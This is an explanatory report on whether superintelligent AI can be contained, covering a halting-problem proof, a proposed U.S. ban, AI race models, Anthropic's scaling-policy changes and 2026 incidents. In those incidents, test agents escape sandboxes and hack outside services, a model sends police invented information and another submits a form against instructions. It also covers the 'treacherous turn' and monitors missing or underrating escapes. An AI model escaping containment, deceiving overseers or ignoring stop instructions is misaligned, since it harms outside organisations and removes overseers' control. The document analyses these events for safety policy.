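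Sceptics can accept the chess comparison and point out that skill does not guarantee victory from every position. The best program will lose to a decent club player if it starts without its queen and both rooks. The people who build a containment system choose the AI's starting position and can make it extremely unfair, just as a solid cell usually holds even a brilliant prisoner. Defenders will also have help from AI systems, which Amodei expects to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously.

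The trouble with this objection is that nobody knows how unfair the starting position is. Chess has a few fixed rules, while a data centre runs millions of lines of code with undiscovered faults, and many people go in and out. An AI that guards another AI may also have faults, particularly if it is the weaker of the two.

The breaches of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. None of these models was a superintelligence, which suggests that containment is weaker in practice than on paper. But at Meta, a mistake in setting up the test had given the model internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). More careful people could have avoided that mistake.

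### A failure that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. If AI failures vary in severity, developers can learn from the minor ones. The Hugging Face incident did little damage by Amodei's account, and it led to new safeguards, outside evaluators and a political debate. If models improve in modest steps, each new one should be only somewhat harder to contain than the previous one, which people will know a lot about.

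Yudkowsky and Soares think this process fails when it matters most, because developers can learn only from systems too weak to take over and must apply the lessons to the first one that is strong enough. Their book compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it after launch to fix a fault that appears only in space.

In what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", a capable system might behave well only until its developers can no longer correct it. It would have reason to do this if it understood that developers correct weak systems that behave badly. People could then infer almost nothing from its good record about what it would do later.

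The disagreement is therefore mainly about how well experience with one model carries over to the next. Nobody can measure this for a system that doesn't exist, so both sides rely on comparisons. The premise requires only that one failure *may* be irreversible, which is hard to deny because nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are in circulation. The book's title makes a much stronger claim, which requires that lessons from one model almost certainly won't carry over to the next. The comparison with a space probe can't establish this, particularly as many probes have worked the first time.

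### The proof from the halting problem

Some computer scientists have tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. The best-known attempt is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. Its proof relies on a 1930s result about the halting problem.

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. Many cases are harder to decide, such as a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have not found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. Running it may not answer the question, because a program that has run for a century might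 stop tomorrow.

The halting problem is to write a single checker that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. This program would run forever if the checker answered that it stops, and stop otherwise, so the checker would be wrong about it.

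Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T is only an isolated calculation, so it harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever.
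4. Use Harm to examine HaltHarm, without running it. If the answer is yes, T stops, and if the answer is no, T runs forever. Harm has solved the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title because it relies on a strict definition of "containable". Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm *and* lets it act whenever it would not. Engineers seldom need the second condition. A cautious test can reject every program that it cannot show to be harmless, including many that would have been fine. Browsers do something similar when they stop a web page's script that has run for too long, even though they cannot determine whether it would have finished.

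The proof also does not rule out tests for restricted classes of program. The paper acknowledges that engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, in areas such as train scheduling. It replies that a superintelligence would be useful for problems like epidemics and climate change, and would need freedoms that these methods do not allow. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what people want from AI. That claim is already the first premise of the older argument, and the halting problem does not strengthen it.

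People can settle particular cases even among unrestricted programs. The paper illustrates the difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. In 1989 two researchers found a program with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the preprint appeared, nobody could prove that it held the record, because about 40 rival programs remained unresolved. An online group of mostly amateur mathematicians finished the proof in 2024, 35 years after the program was found, even though no general method exists for such problems.

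Turing's result does not apply to physical barriers, because they do not depend on predicting what a program will do. A guard can cut the power after an hour without knowing what the program would have done in the second hour. Such barriers may still fail for other reasons.

The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. The same reasoning shows that no perfect test for harm exists for ordinary laptop programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs run every day without any formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that people could trust a superintelligence in the same way. That doubt is reasonable, but it needs evidence other than the proof.

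The limited memory of real computers does little to weaken the proof in practice. Turing's result concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. In principle, a checker could follow a program on a real computer until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to check in practice.

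No test can correctly sort every possible program into safe and dangerous, so regulators have to choose whether to risk wrongly stopping some safe systems or wrongly allowing some dangerous ones.

### A ban on building it

If no barrier can hold a superintelligence, the remaining option is to stop people from building one. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. People with so little else in common could sign because the statement leaves out what they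 would argue about, such as who would enforce the ban and who would decide that scientists agree.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had to be more specific. Sanders had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. In September he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Its main terms are:

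- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment;
- monitoring of frontier systems at every stage, with the department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence;
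- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the bans, and for companies a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution;
- a national policy of seeking international agreements, with export controls, so that nobody else builds superintelligence either.

The bill's definition is its weakest part, and it changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from Sanders and Casar, covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that could include models already on sale. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". This is narrower, but it does not specify which domains count or whether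 the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, whatever its general abilities, and nobody has a safe way to test for that.

The pause partly makes up for this. It covers all advanced development until the department has rules, so nobody has to recognise superintelligence at the moment it appears. Like the cautious test in the previous section, it stops many safe systems to avoid missing a dangerous one. How long those safe systems are held up depends on how quickly the department works, and a new department could easily take years.

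Supporters of the bill include employees of the companies it would restrict. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders and Casar point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. They say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks, which partly answers the criticism but falls well short of a halt.

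The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his objections apply equally to a ban. Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he argues in his November essay that the benefits of AI are great and says he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Casar replied the same evening that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams.

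The only answer to the argument that no barrier holds is Amodei's belief that careful developers can make AI safe. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it will benefit neither an authoritarian government that builds one first nor the patients it was supposed to cure. If Amodei is right, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits to prevent a disaster that was avoidable anyway. His promise to stop is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on a company noticing in time that it was wrong. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will become.

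Amodei separately claims that a stop is infeasible, and the bill's sponsors accept part of that claim. An American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory, and Sanders says that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require an agreement with China. He cites the precedent of Ronald Reagan, who detested communism but negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

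## The case that restraint helps those who refuse it

Sanders accepts that an American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory. Critics of restraint go further and argue that any limit slows only the people who obey it, to everyone else's benefit. Some think a rival state would gain most, while others point to criminals and terrorists, a less careful company, or attackers whose targets have lost their best tools for defence. These arguments depend on different facts, and two of them lead to opposite conclusions about regulation.

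### Who stands to gain

Andreessen (2023), an American technology investor, wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He argued that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that approach around the world, so he wanted the West to develop AI with "maximum force and speed".

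The Trump administration takes a similar position. In September 2026 the president vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Days later, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Amodei has the same fear but draws a different conclusion. He wrote in September that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down together without giving up the American lead, as long as the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

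One argument against restricting AI is that criminals and terrorists will get it whatever the law says. Andreessen agrees that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, as Fortune (2023) reported. But he does not think restrictions are the solution, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers. He would rather use AI for defence, such as in systems that let people prove their identity and the authenticity of their photographs. On this view, restrictions would deprive honest people of a useful tool and barely hinder criminals.

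AI companies mostly worry about each other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is an argument for regulation that covers all developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. The argument that restraint helps rival states, by contrast, usually leads people to oppose such regulation.

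The remaining argument is about attackers and defenders. In a 2024 essay on open-weight models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more compute. Andreessen also wants open-source AI to spread without barriers, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* The worry is that a guardrail may stop a model from helping a hospital engineer find a security flaw, while an attacker with an unrestricted model finds it anyway.

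### What the arguments assume

Spelled out in full, the case against restraint makes five claims:

1. Limits bind only those who comply.
2. Those who ignore the limits can reach the same capability.
3. They can do so soon enough to matter.
4. Having the capability first protects whoever has it.
5. The harm from falling behind outweighs the safety gained.

All four versions rely on the claim about compliance and on the final comparison of harms. They differ on the other three:

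| Who gains | Can they reach the same capability? | How soon? | Does having it protect anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state | It must be able to build, steal or copy a frontier model. | Before the leader has made good use of the delay. | Yes. The leader must be able to turn a head start into lasting security. |
| Criminals and terrorists | They only need access to a capable model that somebody else built. | Before society has prepared for it. | Not required. A limit that fails to stop criminals is a waste even if AI is no use against them. |
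| A less careful company | Yes, and this is easy to believe of companies that are months apart. | Before the careful company has finished its safety work. | In a different sense. The careful company must do more good at the frontier than it could from behind. |
| Attackers | They need tools about as good as the ones defenders have lost. | Before defenders have repaired their weaknesses. | Yes. The tools must help defenders at least as much as attackers. |

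People who make these arguments often ignore timing. Suppose a rival is two years behind and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. A six-month pause cuts the lead to 18 months, which is a real loss, but the side that paused is still ahead. If the rival is only four months behind, the same pause puts it two months ahead. Judging the argument therefore requires measuring how far behind the rival is.

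The claim about protection is more plausible for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software before criminals do can repair it, often within days. Knowing first helps a government much less when the threat is a dangerous virus that someone could make, because it still has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it.

The final comparison also needs at least rough numbers. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 5% but make a rival's victory ten percentage points more likely. The pause is worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be less than half as bad as the disaster. Someone who thinks Chinese leadership in AI would be almost as bad as the disaster should reject this pause, and someone who thinks it would be merely unpleasant should support it, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

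### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

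Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. If both take full precautions, they score −0.2 and −0.4, so A wins and there is no disaster. But if B reduces its safety to 0.7, it scores −0.1 and wins, with a 30% risk of disaster. Team A loses because it was more careful, even though it is more capable. So far, the model supports the critics of restraint.

But A can respond by reducing its own safety, then B can reduce its safety further, and so on. Where this stops depends on enmity, *e*, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

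If the teams know each other's capabilities, A wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Its lead here is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, its safety falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety falls only to 0.4, and the risk is 60%. B could then win only by reducing its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting A win gives B a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is at least as good, so B has no reason to cut its safety that far. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, A can take full precautions and still win.

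Real teams do not know exactly how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A low µ means that cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
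|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The 50% in the top row comes from weighing the gain from a small cut in safety against the added risk. Suppose both teams have a safety level of *s*, and one lowers its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and with an enmity of 1, winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams cut safety to 0.5. Each then has a one in four chance of building a successful AI, compared with one in two if both had kept to full safety.

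Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Having more teams usually increases it, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to come first among many.

More surprisingly, the race is never safer when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nobody's, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This counts against calls for companies to publish more about their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. The model also leaves out information about rivals' precautions, which embedded evaluators would mainly provide. A team that knows its rival is being careful may have less reason to hurry.

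These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is one finish line, that only the winner can cause a disaster and that everyone knows how dangerous each shortcut is. In reality, companies release a series of AI systems, can learn from the early ones and disagree widely about the danger. The model is more useful for showing that a team that is careful alone can lose, even though all the teams would be better off if they were careful together. This supports the critics' complaint about acting alone but not their usual remedy of going faster, because going faster is how the teams in the model raise the risk of disaster.

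### Why winning may be worth nothing

A common reply is that people have nothing to win in the AI race, because the winner may be the AI itself. Grace (2023) argues this in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had worked through the logic a year earlier. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build. Each player starts with ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what she calls the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds. The third game mixes the two, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. One player's expected gains and losses are as follows:

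| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse choice in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best by doing what the other does, so both can safely hold back as long as each expects the other to.

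Grace says she made these numbers up, but they show how much the best choice depends on the danger. With the same payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below 45%, while joining in once the other player builds is worthwhile up to 90%. This gives the critics a good answer to Grace, because one optimist is enough to start a race that the pessimist considers probably fatal. A rival who thinks the risk is 10% will build regardless, and a player who thinks it is 60% then does best to build too. Evidence about the danger matters so much because convincing the optimist would help both of them.

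Grace also has a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. It shows that going faster isn't automatically the right response to a rival who races. In one example, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the other player puts everything into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because she assumes that half the benefit of one player's safety work also reaches the other. Getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She admits that such models probably aren't very good, and this one depends heavily on the rival being able and willing to use the safety work.

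### What a leader gives its followers

People who want to stay ahead also tend to overlook that their own progress helps their rivals. The leader shows what is possible and creates models that others can steal or learn from. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that being ahead accelerates the field. He also rejects the idea that his company's "Race to the Top" means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although other people at careful companies may well think this way.

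In a policy paper about competition between the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Decoder reported that Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and American compute in data centres abroad. If that is right, the United States could protect part of its lead by enforcing its export rules and guarding its models better. Neither measure requires American companies to go faster, and a company that tries to extend the lead by releasing a more capable model before securing it may shorten the lead instead.

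This reply has limits because Chinese companies also do their own research, which they would continue during an American pause. The more they rely on that research instead of copying, the more a pause hurts the United States and the stronger the case against restraint becomes, since copying slows down when there is nothing new to copy.

### Predictions that cause races

The belief that "if we don't build it, someone else will" can also be self-fulfilling. If each side expects the other to race, each has a reason to start, even if both would rather not. Grace thinks people find the idea of a race hard to let go of, even when the incentives don't support it. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down.

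Andreessen said that officials in Washington who had been talking about the risks of AI began to say "we need to beat the Chinese" when someone mentioned China, according to Fortune (2023). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar change in policy around 2021 and 2022, when concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general became concern about China in particular. The United States then tried to help its own companies reach human-level AI first and to slow China down, starting with export controls in October 2022.

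This history is consistent with a self-fulfilling prediction but does not prove one, because China might have pursued advanced AI just as hard without the export controls. The fear that a rival will race can help cause a race and still be correct, if the rival was going to race anyway. Critics of a pause argue, as an article in Mint sets out, that the United States and China each fear falling behind too much to sustain one. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that trying to reduce the fear is still worthwhile, because enmity is one of the few factors in the model that people can change by talking to each other.

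### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, shows how this argument can weaken a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. PC Gamer reported that the original text required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

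The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

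Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
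- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

That leaves out the case in which Anthropic has a close competitor and lacks strong evidence that the competitor is careful. A race is most dangerous in this case, which is also a likely one among the leading American companies. If two companies with this policy are equally advanced, and both are careful but neither can prove it, neither has to pause, although both might prefer to. An outside evaluator whom both trusted could change that by confirming what each is doing.

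Competition was the main reason Anthropic gave. One of its executives told *Time*, as Semafor reported, that it made little sense to make commitments alone if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to competition. Its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might have needed were also beyond any one company. It cited research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. Keeping a promise to pause until then could have meant waiting a very long time.

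Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but came to support it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, or one that would tempt it to understate the danger and so avoid pausing. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally.

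They still see two serious drawbacks. A pause by a leading company would have been a convincing warning to governments, and a report that describes unacceptable risks while justifying a release would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and may now feel free to weaken theirs. Mowshowitz focused on trust. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. If companies can drop a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, their competitors have little reason to rely on the next one.

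Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In October, the company said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Amodei describes the company's November measures, including the postponed training run, as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic was willing to lose some of its competitive position without waiting for its competitors to do the same. That counts against the strongest form of the argument, in which no company can ever slow down alone. But a company a few months ahead can lose six weeks and still lead. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if a pause meant losing its place at the frontier.

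## Does cutting AI systems off from the internet work?

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026, each time after agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. It now trains those models without access to the live internet, and Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal tests. How much these measures improve safety depends on how complete the isolation is and how quickly people react when it fails.

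### From filtered access to an air gap

OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which are software that behaves like separate machines. When a model edits a presentation, for example, the edit happens in the sandbox and not on anyone's real computer. How isolated a sandbox is depends on which connections its operators leave open.

With filtered access, operators block most connections and allow a few that the agent needs for its work. For example, an agent that writes software needs to download packages of existing code. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox filters access this way. Code running there could not connect to the internet in general, but could fetch packages through an internal service and files from certain public addresses. Filtering prevents most contact with strangers' computers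 and leaves the agent nearly as useful. However, every permitted connection is a possible way out, so someone has to check each one.

A stricter method is to give the agent an offline copy of the web. It can search, click and read much as it would online, but the pages come from the developer's own machines, and nobody outside receives the forms it fills in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI calls its version an "offline world" and says that the live internet is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The developer has to collect and store a vast number of pages, which gradually go out of date. It also has to simulate whatever a stored page cannot do, such as selling a seat on an airline's website.

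An offline copy limits what the agent should be able to reach, but the data centre usually stays online so that staff can work remotely. An air gap removes that connection too. This would protect outsiders from the model and make it much harder for them to steal the weights.

The main drawback of an air gap is that researchers have to move to the data centres. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that an air gap would in effect mean installing research teams inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden if only one company did this.

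Adler's word "alone" matters because a legal requirement to air-gap would burden domestic rivals equally, as a compulsory waiting period would. A developer could also air-gap only its most dangerous tests, which would require far fewer people on site.

Even an air gap can fail, because people and equipment still go in and out. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged isolated machinery at an Iranian uranium plant, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. An air gap also doesn't stop a model from persuading the people who read its answers.

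### The breaches of 2026

The most serious known failure came in July, when OpenAI agents under test got out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had run the models without their usual guardrails because it expected them to stay in the sandbox, as Business Standard reports. When the sandbox failed, there was much less left to restrain the agents.

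People had a chance to step in earlier. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An OpenAI security engineer later told a conference that the company did not realise its models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

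On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked outside companies in three cases. It attributed all three to a mistake by Irregular, a contractor that had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta blamed the same contractor for its own incident. These cases show that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated a model. They provide little evidence of how well isolation holds against a capable model, because the tests were never isolated.

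Both companies then searched their records and found more incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more, which affected government websites in the United States and Australia and, in some cases, leaked private images from ChatGPT users. It has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes milder cases that Anthropic found in its search. In one, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which ended up as spam and went no further. In another, a model submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data.

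The number of incidents is hard to interpret because the companies have not said how many runs they did in total. A hundred failures would suggest a strong barrier if there were a hundred million runs, but hardly any barrier if there were ten thousand.

### Two and a half hours on 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France, apparently as a test, and then sent 18 more messages. No harm came of it, but the response was slow. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report:

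- 9:50: the agent receives its first reply from outside.
- 10:02: the monitoring system raises its highest alert.
- 10:05: a human reviewer sees the alert.
- 12:34: staff stop the run by hand.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* puts the alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, presumably because it counts from slightly before the first reply. Either way, detection was quick. The automatic stop that should then have ended the run failed, and OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the failure caused confusion about whether to stop the run at all. The manual stop came 164 minutes after the first reply and 149 minutes after a person had seen the alert.

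OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet. Monitoring did detect the escape on 20 September, but this was of limited use because nobody acted on it for two and a half hours.

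Monitoring was less reliable in other cases. When OpenAI looked further, it found that agents had reached outside services on other occasions and that the monitoring system had sometimes underrated the severity of these incidents. Mediafax reports that some alerts were also misread. When an agent didn't get the information it requested, this was taken as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had already reached the outside.

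Hesitation is understandable if most alerts are false. Suppose one run in 10,000 escapes, and a monitor catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Reviewers would see about 100 false alarms for every real one and would soon expect each alert to be false. OpenAI's actual rate of false alarms is not public, so it is unclear whether this explains the delay. An automatic stop avoids the hesitation, but at these rates it would interrupt about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one. For frontier models, interrupting harmless runs is probably better than reacting late to a dangerous one, because a developer can restart a training run from a saved copy but cannot undo what an agent has done to somebody else's computer.

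Politicians have taken up the idea of an off switch. On the day OpenAI published its report, New York City Council leader Julie Menin presented bills that would require one in every AI system sold in the city. The fine would be $25,000 per case, applied to each agent in a swarm. Republican senator John Kennedy compared the switch in his bill to the cord on a jet ski that cuts the engine when the rider falls off.

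As Infobae points out, OpenAI already had a switch. The automatic one failed, and nobody used the manual one for two and a half hours. A law that merely required companies to have a switch would have changed nothing that Sunday. A more useful law would require developers to test their automatic stops regularly, and staff to end a run within a few minutes of a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

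### Two pauses and an offline web

OpenAI's first pause followed the July breach. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, was likely to be more dangerous in cyberattacks than any of its predecessors. OpenAI also said that meeting its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

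The company announced its new protections on 18 August, and the September escape came less than five weeks later. Kahn rightly concludes that the protections were insufficient, but the September escape was far smaller than the July one, and the company noticed it within minutes instead of learning about it from the victim.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and by 25 September had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, but will not train the model involved any further. It also added two independent blocks, each of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of escape.

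Then, on 9 October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public tests or moved them offline. The company says that when it tried its new blocking tools on the incidents it had found, they stopped every one. That is encouraging but not a hard test, since the engineers knew about those incidents and the next one may look different.

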